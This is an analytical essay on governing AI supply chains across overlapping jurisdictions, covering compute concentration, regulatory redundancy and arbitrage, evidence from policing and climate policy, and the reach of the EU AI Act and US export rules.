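# Polycentric governance of AI supply chains: overlapping jurisdictions and graded obligations

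## The AI supply chain and the idea of many centres of authority

An AI supply chain is the sequence of actors that make, host, train, modify, supply and use an AI model. Different companies design chips, manufacture them and rent out computing power, and the organisation that trains a model may know little about where people end up using it. These actors are often in different countries, each with its own laws, and no single government has authority over all of them. Political scientists use the term polycentric governance for rule by several formally independent decision-making centres that overlap and take account of one another, and scholars now apply it to AI.

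Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100 chips, AI processors designed by the American company NVIDIA, to train a language model. The chips are in a Malaysian data centre run by a Singaporean company. A French company then adapts the model for medical use, and a German hospital uses the adapted version. Each step could be an ordinary commercial arrangement, yet together they involve people or machines in five countries, not counting where the chips came from.

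### From the chip to the hospital

*The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) traces the AI supply chain back to the mines, reporting that NVIDIA obtained tantalum, tin and gold for its AI chips from 259 companies. Later stages depend on far fewer companies. NVIDIA designs its chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, using machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only one company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, can supply these machines. According to figures cited in the paper, NVIDIA has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for top-end AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of AI chips.

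A chip supplier can stop a great deal of downstream activity by refusing a sale, but it has limited knowledge of how its chips are used. Although NVIDIA knows its direct buyers, a chip may pass through distributors and server builders before it reaches a data centre, and the company does not learn from an ordinary sale which model someone will train on it.

The next link in the chain is the compute provider, a company that runs data centres or rents out their computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the cloud capacity that advanced training needs, according to Muldoon and colleagues, though smaller operators like the Singaporean company also sell it. A compute provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but it usually does not inspect the customer's data or code. It can intervene unusually directly, by cutting off a customer in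 the middle of a training run.

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. EU law uses the word "provider" for the organisation that places a model on the market. Training means running large amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. A large model has billions of weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Engineers measure the total computation used in training by counting individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. It also requires chips, often in a different data centre from the one used for training.

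Developers see more of a model than anyone else, including its training data, test results and known faults. Their ability to stop someone using it depends on how they supply it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can cut off a customer, but one that publishes the weights for download cannot recall the copies.

A downstream modifier changes someone else's model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training the existing weights further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. This normally costs far less than training a model from scratch. The French company knows its own medical data and how its changes affected the model in its own tests, but it may know very little about the data used to train the original model. It can withhold only its own version.

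The deployer, here the hospital, uses the system in its own work or offers it to the public. Doctors and nurses notice problems that nobody upstream can, such as a wrong dose in a summary or advice that is wrong for one group of patients. The hospital can switch the system off on its wards, but the same model keeps running elsewhere. The patient may not know that a model had any part in the treatment.

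The companies with the broadest power to intervene see little of how the AI is eventually used, while the people who see the harm can stop only their own part of it. Secrecy widens this gap. Muldoon and colleagues note that many companies treat their suppliers' identities as a strategic secret, and a single company can have hundreds of suppliers.

### A concentrated network

Companies rarely keep to one stage. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and builds them into its own products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the chain as a network of organisations linked by their dealings. The study starts from 36 large model developers and searches Google month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracts relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents.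 After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, with a relationship counted once for each month in which it appears.

The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80 per cent of the ties. The share is 85.5 per cent in computing and hardware, 84.6 per cent in models and 71.1 per cent in data. Cen and colleagues also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of every company's share, HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², and it equals 1 when one company has everything. The inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equal companies that would produce the same index. In computing and hardware the index is 0.054, so the 740 companies there are as concentrated as about 18 equal ones would be.

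The researchers mapped who depends on whom using SpringRank, a method that places suppliers above the organisations they supply, even where the network contains loops. TSMC ranked furthest upstream, followed by other chip and data-centre companies. Buyers, including US federal agencies, Uber and Salesforce, ranked at the bottom. The researchers also sorted the computing network into clusters of closely connected actors and counted each actor's partners outside its own cluster. NVIDIA had 165 and AMD, in second place, had 48, so a failure at NVIDIA would probably spread a long way.

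These figures count publicly reported ties, mostly from sources in English, and do not measure money or chips. Because the search began with large model developers, the map is dense around them and thin elsewhere, and it might miss a private contract between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer. The extraction looks sound. In a check of 50 relationships, 45 matched their source in every field, one had a wrong status, and the researchers could not check the other four. Their conclusion that concentration is rising is less secure. The share of the top tenth has tended to grow since late 2023, but so has 1/HHI, which rises when ties spread over more companies.

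The main point for governance holds despite these doubts. A state with power over one of a few upstream companies can affect a very large number of organisations abroad, and few states have such power.

### Three forms of jurisdiction

Such a hold needs a legal basis. Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020) define authority as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. Jurisdiction is the legal reach of that authority, and a guide from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) sets out its three usual forms. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a country's ability to apply its law to persons, conduct or interests. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its ability to bring persons or things before its courts or tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its ability to compel people to obey or to punish them if they do not.

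A state can have one of the three forms of jurisdiction without the others. If the US government makes a rule about who may use H100 chips anywhere in the world, it has exercised jurisdiction to prescribe. An American court might then hear a case against the Singaporean operator. But American officers may not enter the Malaysian data centre and unplug the servers unless Malaysia agrees. International law sets different limits for each form, as *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, explains, and states often claim less than those limits allow.

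A jurisdictional hook is the fact that gives a state its claim to jurisdiction. It may be the location of a server, the nationality of a company, the sale of a product in the state's market, or the use of the state's technology. In the imaginary case, several states have hooks at once, sometimes over the same actor.

### Polycentric governance and its neighbours

The vocabulary for that situation comes from an argument about American cities. Mid-twentieth-century reformers complained that a typical metropolitan area had too many governments, with cities, counties and special districts overlapping and duplicating one another's work. They wanted a single government for the whole area, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called "Gargantua". Ostrom and his colleagues thought the reformers' diagnosis premature and proposed treating the metropolis as a polycentric political system, with "many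 centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

The essay, which Vincent Ostrom reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), treats whether such centres form a system as a question of fact. They function as a system to the extent that they take each other into account as competitors, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to some mechanism that resolves their conflicts, and behave in consistent and predictable ways as a result. In southern California, for example, several water suppliers pumped from the same underground basins and took their conflicting claims to the state courts, whose rulings came to supply many of the region's basic water policies.

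*Polycentricity* (Ostrom, 1972) contrasts polycentric orders with monocentric ones. In a monocentric order, a single office or body at the top of a hierarchy has the final power to determine, enforce and change legal relationships, backed by a monopoly of legitimate force. In a polycentric order, many bodies hold limited and fairly independent powers of this kind, and none has the monopoly. Real systems mix the two; for example, a ministry with a strict chain of command can be one centre among many.

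A polycentric system needs more than a large number of authorities. They must also share rules and adjust to one another, or the system is merely fragmented. Ostrom took the word polycentricity from Michael Polanyi, who used it for independent elements that adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Ostrom admitted that the 1961 essay had seriously neglected the rules. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity: From Polanyi to Ostrom, and Beyond*, make them part of the definition, with decision centres operating under an overarching set of rules. If American and Malaysian officials each investigated the same data centre without knowing or caring what the other had found, that would be fragmentation. The arrangement would begin to be polycentric if they agreed on who goes first and the second team used the first team's records.

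The legal scholar Urs Gasser applies the term to AI in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, pointing to multiple centres of decision, overlapping responsibilities and the absence of any body with ultimate authority. This is accurate but leaves out the shared rules. The European Union and its member states plainly have an overarching set of rules, but the one shared by China, Malaysia and the United States is much thinner. The arrangement as a whole may therefore still be largely fragmented rather than polycentric in Ostrom's sense.

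International relations has a narrower concept, the regime complex. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term for a set of overlapping international institutions that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy. Five international regimes, including the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity, dealt with different aspects of who owns seeds and plant genes, and a deal in one forum did not automatically override a deal in another. AI has the beginnings of something similar in the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, all of which Gasser lists. Polycentric governance also includes national regulators, regional governments and cities. It requires its participants to adjust to one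 another at least somewhat, whereas the rules in a regime complex can contradict each other for years.

The centres also differ in design. Hooghe and Marks (2003), in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, contrast general-purpose governments with task-specific bodies, and use "jurisdiction" to mean the governing body itself. General-purpose governments handle many matters together, last for decades and nest inside one another, so that a person lives in one town, one region and one country. A task-specific body does one job over whatever area the job requires. Its membership can cut across that of other bodies, and its founders can dissolve it when it is no longer needed. American special districts, which run services such as water supply and fire protection, are of this type; their number rose from 12,340 in 1952 to 35,356 in 2002. Hooghe and Marks regard the two designs as complementary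 and observe that task-specific bodies generally sit within a framework of general-purpose governments.

Malaysia, Germany and the European Union are general-purpose governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states align their export-control lists, is a task-specific body whose members include the United States, France and Germany but not China, Malaysia or Singapore. A national export-control office or medical-device regulator falls between the two types. It has a single task, but its powers come from one state and largely share that state's limits. Most of the authorities with a claim on the imaginary case are of this mixed type.

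### Who has a claim on the imaginary case

| Actor | Location | Main authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | United States | Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency of the Department of Commerce |
| Data centre | Malaysia | Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry; Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission |
| Operator of the data centre | Singapore | Singapore Customs, for strategic goods; Infocomm Media Development Authority |
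| Developer | China | Cyberspace Administration of China; Ministry of Commerce, for exports of technology |
| Downstream modifier | France | European Commission, through its AI Office; DGCCRF, the consumer-protection agency; CNIL, the data-protection authority |
| Deployer | Germany | Federal Network Agency, for AI; Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices; data-protection authorities |

An authority in one row may also claim jurisdiction over activity in another. The Bureau of Industry and Security may assert authority over the chips after they reach Malaysia, and the European Commission may assert it over the Chinese developer if its model enters the EU market. Taiwan and the Netherlands have their own export rules for the manufacture of the chips. A patient with a complaint could go to a German court, whatever the regulators decide. The European Union has a settled legal order,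 with EU law above French and German law, but no comparable order exists among Washington, Beijing, Kuala Lumpur and Singapore.

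## When several regulators do better than one, and when they do worse

At least a dozen authorities have some claim to regulate the model in the imaginary case, but that alone does not make the patient in the German hospital any safer. Overlap has four commonly claimed advantages, each of which can fail in its own way. A second regulator may catch what the first one missed. Several regulators can try different rules and compare the results. A regulator close to the users knows their circumstances, and a company finds it harder to win over many regulators than one.

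### Redundancy and shared blind spots

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that organisations need redundancy, although reformers have often treated duplication in government as waste. The paper opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, after the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error.

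Having several regulators test the same model can make a dangerous fault much less likely to go unnoticed. Suppose three regulators each test for the fault, and each misses it 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, so that one regulator's failure makes another's no more likely, all three miss the fault only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

Suppose that half of each regulator's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they all rely on the developer's own test results. In 15 per cent of cases, all three miss the fault because of the blind spot. In the other 85 per cent, each regulator independently misses it with probability 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176, so its overall miss rate is still 30 per cent. The chance that all three miss the fault is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³, or about 15.5 per cent. This is nearly six times the figure for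 independent regulators.

Adding regulators also raises the chance that at least one will block a safe model. If any one of the three can block a model, and each independently blocks 10 per cent of safe models, a safe model has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, chance of being blocked.

| Regulators, each with a veto | All miss a danger (independent errors) | All miss a danger (half of misses shared) | At least one blocks a safe model (independent errors) |
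|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.0% | 41.0% |

When regulators share a blind spot, the second one provides almost all of the benefit of adding regulators. Adding more cannot bring the share of dangerous models let through below 15 per cent, but it does increase the number of models wrongly blocked. Requiring two of the three regulators to object would cut wrongful blocking to 2.8 per cent, but with independent errors it would let through 21.6 per cent of dangerous models, only a modest improvement on a single regulator.

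The value of the vetoes depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, one regulator lets through an average of 3 dangerous models and blocks 99 safe ones. Three independent regulators with vetoes let through an average of 0.27 dangerous models and block 268 safe ones, so they block about 62 more safe models for every extra dangerous one they catch. That could be worthwhile if the danger is help with making a biological weapon, but it would not be if the danger is a badly written summary.

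The calculation also assumes that regulators work as hard together as they would alone. Ting (2003) points out in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier theories took agencies' behaviour as given. In Ting's mathematical model, a political leader chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies choose how hard to work, and may want different policies from the leader's. An agency might relax because it expects another to do the checking. If each of three independent regulators became careless and missed 67 per cent of dangers, together they would miss 30 per cent, no better than one careful regulator.

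A long list of authorities in an AI supply chain can give a false impression of redundancy. An American official who approves the export of H100 chips has not checked whether a model trained on them recommends safe doses. That official and the medical regulator who reviews the model protect the public against different dangers, so neither is a backup for the other.

Even regulators who examine the same danger may share assumptions. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that the European Union, the United States and China have all understood AI by analogy with older technologies, such as consumer products, infrastructure and online platforms. They cite an MIT mapping project which found that regulators concentrate on the late stages of an AI system's life, when people are already using it. Regulators in all three jurisdictions could then miss a fault that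 arises in a model's design, and for the same reason. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues still favour a polycentric system, because they want to prevent any one institution from accumulating too much power.

### Experiment and regulatory arbitrage

Having several governments try different rules can be useful when nobody is sure which ones work. One might require tests before release, another might require prompt accident reports, and each could copy whatever worked better. Governments will do this only if they measure results in comparable ways and are willing to abandon their own rules when those fail.

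Differences between rules also give companies a reason to arrange their activities so that more lenient rules apply, for example by training a model in another country. This is called regulatory arbitrage. If governments relax their own rules to keep the business, they compete to be more lenient, and a rule succeeds by attracting companies, whether or not it protects anyone.

Suppose that, in the previous example, a developer needs approval from only one of the three regulators and can try each in turn. A dangerous model then gets through unless all three notice the fault. If their errors are independent, it gets through 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7 per cent, of the time, more than twice as often as with a single regulator.

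The same three regulators can therefore be much stricter or much laxer than one, depending on whether a company must satisfy all of them or can choose among them. The imaginary case includes both situations. If Malaysia tightened its rules, the Chinese developer could try to rent chips in another country. EU law would be harder to avoid if the developer wanted European customers, because much of that law applies to models sold in Europe wherever they were trained.

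The evidence of regulatory arbitrage in AI is weaker than the frequency of the claim suggests. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, says companies tend to seek out permissive jurisdictions but does not measure how often they do. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report industry warnings that compliance costs will drive development elsewhere, but companies have reason to give such warnings even if they do not plan to leave. Some computing has moved to South-East Asia, which may be an example of arbitrage, although cheap land and electricity could also attract data centres there.

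### Local knowledge, cost and blame

A regulator in Germany is better placed than one in Washington to know how German nurses record doses and what they do when a computer's advice looks wrong. Local regulators can fit their rules to such details. But a company selling in several places may then have to prove the same thing repeatedly. Something similar happens in American law on digital currencies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount that Bitcoin and similar assets are property for federal tax purposes and commodities under the futures regulator's rules, and that those meeting the legal test for an investment contract are also securities. Critics who call American state laws on AI a patchwork raise the same problem.

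Regulators could save money by accepting a single test report, but they would then share any errors in it. Real redundancy requires some repeated work. Regulators can safely share forms, definitions and basic facts about a company, while each runs its own tests to decide whether to block a model.

Overlapping jurisdictions can limit the effects of capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A company that has won over one regulator may still face an investigation by another. This protection weakens when the same few companies lobby all the regulators and supply most of the technical expertise, as could easily happen in a field as concentrated as AI.

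Having many regulators can also make it unclear whom to blame. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces this worry to a dispute in the early 1940s between the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer. Finer held that democratic government depends on clear lines of command and control. If a patient receives a wrong dose, the medical-device authority might blame the original model, while the European Commission might blame the French company's adaptation. Each might be partly right, and the hospital could go on using the model while they argued.

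### What American police forces show

The best-known evidence in favour of having many small authorities comes from American policing. National commissions had repeatedly recommended eliminating most small police departments, on the theory that large ones would be cheaper and more effective. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues tested that theory by surveying residents of similar neighbourhoods served by departments of different sizes.

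*Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) summarises a comparison of small and large police forces in Indianapolis. Researchers paired three independent towns of 12,000 to 16,000 people, with forces of 18 to 25 officers, with similar adjacent neighbourhoods served by the city's force of more than 1,100. The large force did no better on any measure. Residents it served were more often victims of crime and reported slower responses and less help. The towns spent somewhat more on policing, at $12.76 a head against an estimated $10.72, so the study could not settle which arrangement was more efficient.

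Colleagues repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville and again found small departments more effective. Residents of the matched areas reported almost identical rates of being stopped by local police, which counts against the idea that small forces won goodwill through leniency. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker compared Chicago's police with two neighbourhood-sized departments serving black residents. The Chicago force spent about 14 times as much per person, according to Whitaker and colleagues, but residents' experiences were no better.

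A larger study of 44 St Louis neighbourhoods in 1972 found that the best size for a police department depended on the measure. Crime victims were rarer than average in 78 per cent of neighbourhoods whose departments had ten or fewer full-time officers, compared with 42 to 45 per cent of those with medium (11 to 76 officers) or large departments. But medium departments did best at helping residents, and residents of neighbourhoods with large departments were less likely to know someone the police had mistreated.

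These studies deal mainly with the size of police departments, not overlap. A small town with its own force still has only one main force, and the group's work in 80 metropolitan areas found that departments rarely duplicated each other's services to the same residents. A separate analysis of national survey data came closer to testing the number of authorities, but its results depended on how the researchers counted them. Having more departments per 100,000 people was not associated with worse service or higher costs. When the researchers used the absolute number of departments in a metropolitan area, they found some support for the reformers' view that fewer would be cheaper.

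Consolidation does better in more recent research. *A Multi-Site Assessment of Police Consolidation* (Wilson, Chermak and colleagues, 2018) studied four communities that had combined their police services or bought them from a larger force. Compton, California, began paying the Los Angeles County Sheriff for policing in the early 2000s. Its burglary rate then fell by 39 per cent relative to comparable cities, but violent crime showed no clear change. Its police spending stayed 25 to 34 per cent below the earlier level, and it gained a crime laboratory and better computer systems. The researchers chose communities whose police chiefs had promised to support the project, which may have favoured successful mergers.

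The savings may also come from shifting costs to the county. Rice University's *Disbanding police departments doesn't affect crime levels* reports Boylan's finding that cities that handed policing to their counties spent $70 less per person each year, with no change in homicides. But if every municipality in a county did the same, the sheriff's office would spend an extra $90.80 per person.

Local control may mean little if another government pays for the work. In *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015) review research finding that later community policing programmes, which tried to build closer ties between officers and residents, were generally ineffective. They blame the way federal, state and local agencies interacted, which led police to put federal priorities ahead of the community's.

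The police evidence applies best to the final stage of the AI supply chain, where regulators need local knowledge, such as what is happening on a hospital ward. It applies poorly to testing large models for rare and dangerous abilities, which requires scarce experts and a lot of computing power. Such testing is more like the work of a crime laboratory than a street patrol, and the Ostrom group found that metropolitan areas performed better when only a few organisations provided laboratories and radio communications. The police studies therefore support having local authorities monitor how people use AI and a few specialised bodies test the models.

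### Evidence from climate policy

Climate policy looks more like AI in scale, because the problem crosses borders and no world government can order countries to act. Elinor Ostrom argued that cities, companies and states don't need to wait for a global agreement. According to *A polycentric approach to global climate governance*, the expected benefits are that groups organise themselves, adapt to local conditions, learn by experiment and come to trust one another.

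There is plenty of polycentric climate governance but little proof that it works. *Emergence of polycentric climate governance and its future prospects* (Jordan, Tosun and colleagues, 2015) said that optimism about the new arrangements rested on untested assumptions and that it was too early to judge their effectiveness. *Polycentric Climate Governance* (Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema, 2024) found 86 articles published since 2015 and analysed 28 of them, after excluding purely theoretical work and articles outside its subject. Seven of the 28 studied the national scale and none the global scale, and most of the national and local research came from Europe.

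Kellner and colleagues found that national governments remain important even where much of the activity is local. They learned less about power, which was the main subject of only five articles. They examined how initiatives spread and who supports them, but did not measure how much emissions fell. Their review therefore gives useful evidence about how polycentric systems operate, but cannot show that they reduce emissions more than a centralised system would.

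Voluntary schemes can also disappear without anyone finding out whether they worked. Many lack procedures for monitoring and evaluation, as Future Earth's *Can bottom-up climate action save the day?* explains. Many of the partnerships between governments and companies that began at the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development quietly lapsed. Such schemes are especially vulnerable when states withdraw their support.

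Climate regulators can more easily learn from one another because almost every country belongs to the UN climate convention, which sets a common goal and requires reporting, and because they can compare results in tonnes of greenhouse gas. AI has neither a comparable convention nor a common unit of harm. Training compute can't serve as that unit, because two models trained with the same number of FLOP can pose very different risks. If such learning has been hard to demonstrate for climate policy, it will probably be harder to demonstrate for AI.

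### One international body or many

The same disagreement appears in proposals for international AI institutions. A single body could pool expertise and spare small countries from having to follow negotiations in a dozen places. But it could also be slow to change, and a mistake in its rules would spread everywhere. According to a summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp concluded in 2020 that fragmentation has drawbacks but also lets competing forums experiment and adapt.

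Maas developed this line of thought in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Chesterman's review essay, Maas rejects the search for a single institutional blueprint and offers tools for judging whether a set of institutions is effective, resilient and coherent. He thinks a fragmented system leaves room for experiment and mutual learning, and that it reflects a world with several centres of power. He also acknowledges that cooperation could reduce arbitrage.

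Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore who worked on the UN's 2024 report on governing AI, thinks Maas's argument leaves out the people who would have to build the institutions. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, using the word more than 400 times by Chesterman's count. States and companies have different powers and often little reason to use them for a common purpose. A few private companies decide which advanced models to build, what safeguards to add and when to release them. Chesterman argues that institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power.

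In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. The UN estimated in the same year that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred or more had joined none. For most countries, the problem is absence from the existing institutions rather than an excess of them.

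The objection is strong, but it does not justify centralisation. A single world body would depend on the same governments and companies, and a powerful state could refuse to join or obey it. Chesterman himself points out that states retain considerable power. For example, American export controls have restricted access to advanced chips. But a new government can change course, as the Trump administration did when it declined to enforce its predecessor's wider rule on the spread of AI technology. Overlapping jurisdictions offer some protection against such reversals, provided another authority has enough power to act when the first withdraws.

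### Letting people choose their government

The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger would take overlap further and make governments compete. They propose "functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions", task-specific bodies whose members can leave for a rival. For example, a town could vote to join one of several police jurisdictions, and that jurisdiction could then tax the town's residents.

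Competition helps here because the people who choose the service also pay for it and suffer if it is bad. Residents who choose a cheap but ineffective police force will suffer more burglaries. An AI developer could make the same kind of choice about its regulator and suffer very little, because the harm falls on patients in another country. A version of the scheme for AI would have to let users choose. Hospitals, for instance, might choose among competing bodies that certify medical models, and be legally responsible for a careless choice. Patients would still need protection from hospitals that chose by price, and few people could judge how technically good the certifiers are.

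### Conditions for useful overlap

A second regulator is most useful when it has its own information about a serious danger. The German medical-device authority could test the French company's model on clinical cases it selected itself, while the European Commission examined the original model. If both regulators only read the same report from the Chinese developer, they would probably make the same mistakes.

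Which regulators can block a model should depend on the harm it could cause. Giving each regulator a veto is easier to justify where a mistake could kill many people and could not be undone. For ordinary faults, one lead authority could decide after consulting the others, which would avoid much of the wrongful blocking that separate vetoes cause. That authority also needs a clear duty to act within a fixed time, so that reports of faults, such as a nurse's report of a wrong dose, are not passed from one office to another.

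None of this will restrain a company that can choose a more lenient regulator. Rules tied to where people use a model are harder to escape than rules tied to where it is trained, because a developer can move its computing more easily than it can replace a large market. The regulator must also be able to impose a penalty that the company will notice. Losing access to hospitals throughout the European Union would probably matter more to the Chinese developer than losing one Malaysian data centre, if it could rent similar chips elsewhere.

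## How far each authority reaches and where it weakens

To impose such a penalty, a regulator needs a legal claim on the company and a practical way to enforce it. The claim comes from a jurisdictional hook, and each kind of hook has its own legal test. A state can pass the test and still have almost no means of enforcing its claim.

### Territory, nationality and effects

American lawyers often take these tests from the *Restatement* of foreign relations law, a summary written and revised by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The *Restatement* is an American reading of international law and does not bind other countries, although few would dispute the parts about territory and nationality.

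Under the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, excerpted on the online casebook platform H2O, a state may make law for persons, property and conduct within its territory. In the imaginary case, Malaysia easily meets this test because the servers are there, even though a Singaporean company runs them for a Chinese customer. But the developer's engineers may be running the training from Shanghai, in which case part of it takes place in China too. The earlier *Restatement (Third)* covers conduct that takes place "wholly or in substantial part" in a state's territory, so both countries could then claim the same training run.

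Nationality lets a state regulate its own people and companies abroad. China can give orders to the Chinese developer about its work in Malaysia, and Singapore can do the same to the data centre's operator. International law usually treats a company as a national of the country where it is incorporated, so a developer could weaken its home state's authority by setting up a foreign subsidiary. American export rules, however, classify a company by where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

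A state may also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. If someone trained a model in Malaysia to break into German hospitals' computers, Germany could apply its criminal law even though nothing had happened in Germany until the attack. The third edition also included conduct merely intended to have such an effect. For AI, the reach of this rule depends largely on how "substantial" is read. A popular model has some effect in almost every country, so a loose reading would let nearly two hundred states regulate its developer.

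### Selling into the European market

The European Union defines its reach more specifically in the AI Act, its main law on the subject. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a product on the market means making it available there for the first time, even for free. If the Chinese developer supplies its model to the French company, the Act covers the developer even if it has no office, server or employee in Europe.

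Article 2 also extends the Act to companies outside the Union when people in the Union use the output of their AI systems. Suppose the German hospital sent its scans to a company in Malaysia, which ran them through its own AI system and sent back a written report. The company would have sold no AI system in Europe, but the Act would apply because the hospital would be using the output there. Without this rule, a European organisation could avoid the Act by having someone abroad run the system.

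How much the foreign company must know is uncertain. The preamble to the Act refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while Article 2 requires only that the output "is used" there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) calls this difference slight but material. If the Malaysian company wrote its report for a clinic in Bangkok, and the clinic forwarded it to Berlin, the company would be covered under the wording of Article 2 but not under that of the preamble. The broader reading is stronger, because a preamble can help a court interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. Applied strictly, though, that reading would bind companies that could not have known their output would be used in the Union.

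The output hook is also limited to providers and deployers of AI systems, meaning working products, and does not mention models on their own. A developer whose model is only a component of someone else's system comes under the Act mainly by placing the model on the market.

The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The EU therefore has no authority under the Act over the training run in Malaysia while it is happening. Its authority begins when the model arrives in Europe and excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

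### Following American technology

The United States can base jurisdiction on goods themselves. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can apply even if the goods contain nothing American and never enter the United States. The factory's use of American-designed equipment can be enough.

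The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has several foreign-direct product rules for different goods. The advanced computing rule, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, applies only to listed chips, computers and related items that have one of two links to American technology. The first is that the item is the direct product of specified technology or software already under American export law. The second is that it comes from a factory that is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that has a major component that is. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product of using the technology or software, and a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

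The H100 almost certainly qualifies on both grounds, because its design is American and TSMC's factories depend on American tools. That makes it "subject to" American export rules, but a particular sale may not need a licence. Whether it does depends on the type of chip, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

The rule also used to have a geographical limit. The 2024 version covered advanced chips bound for certain groups of countries, and chips bound for anywhere if a company in the deal had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to a Singaporean company in Malaysia could fall outside it. In January 2025 the Biden administration made the scope worldwide as part of a larger rule on the spread of AI technology. The Trump administration formally rescinded the larger rule in November 2026 but, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule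 Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) points out, kept the worldwide scope.

Under the American rule on remote access that took effect in the same month, the licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold, even if their use later changes, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

This jurisdiction is unusual by the standards of the *Restatement*. A Taiwanese factory that supplies a Singaporean company in Malaysia is neither on American territory nor an American national. The third edition recognises a state's claim over foreigners whose conduct abroad is "directed against the security of the state", and the United States justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. But a company that rents out servers for profit is hardly directing its conduct against American security. Malaysia has the stronger legal claim on the data centre,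 though the United States may well have more influence over what happens in it.

### Enforcing a rule abroad

The United States gets that influence without sending anyone to Malaysia, which would require Malaysia's consent. A government that wants foreign companies to obey its rules usually acts at home, by restricting things those companies need.

BIS can refuse a licence for the next shipment of chips or put a company on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot receive American goods without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced Computing Items* describes a May 2025 warning from BIS that a foreign company could be listed for training a model on behalf of a Chinese company, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS's 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced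 Semiconductors*, also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions and a worse status in the American export-control system.

The European Union relies on its market in the same way. Article 2 of the AI Act also covers importers, distributors and the authorised representatives of foreign providers, which can give regulators someone to contact within the EU. A regulator can write to a representative in Paris and hold them responsible for missing documents, which may be easier than finding the right person in Shanghai.

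How well a state can enforce its rules against a company depends on what the company has within the state's reach. A court can freeze a bank account or seize a building. Police can arrest a manager who lives in the country or changes planes there. A regulator can forbid domestic customers to buy from the company and domestic suppliers to sell to it. A company with all of these connections has to take the state seriously, while one with a single minor customer there can give up that customer.

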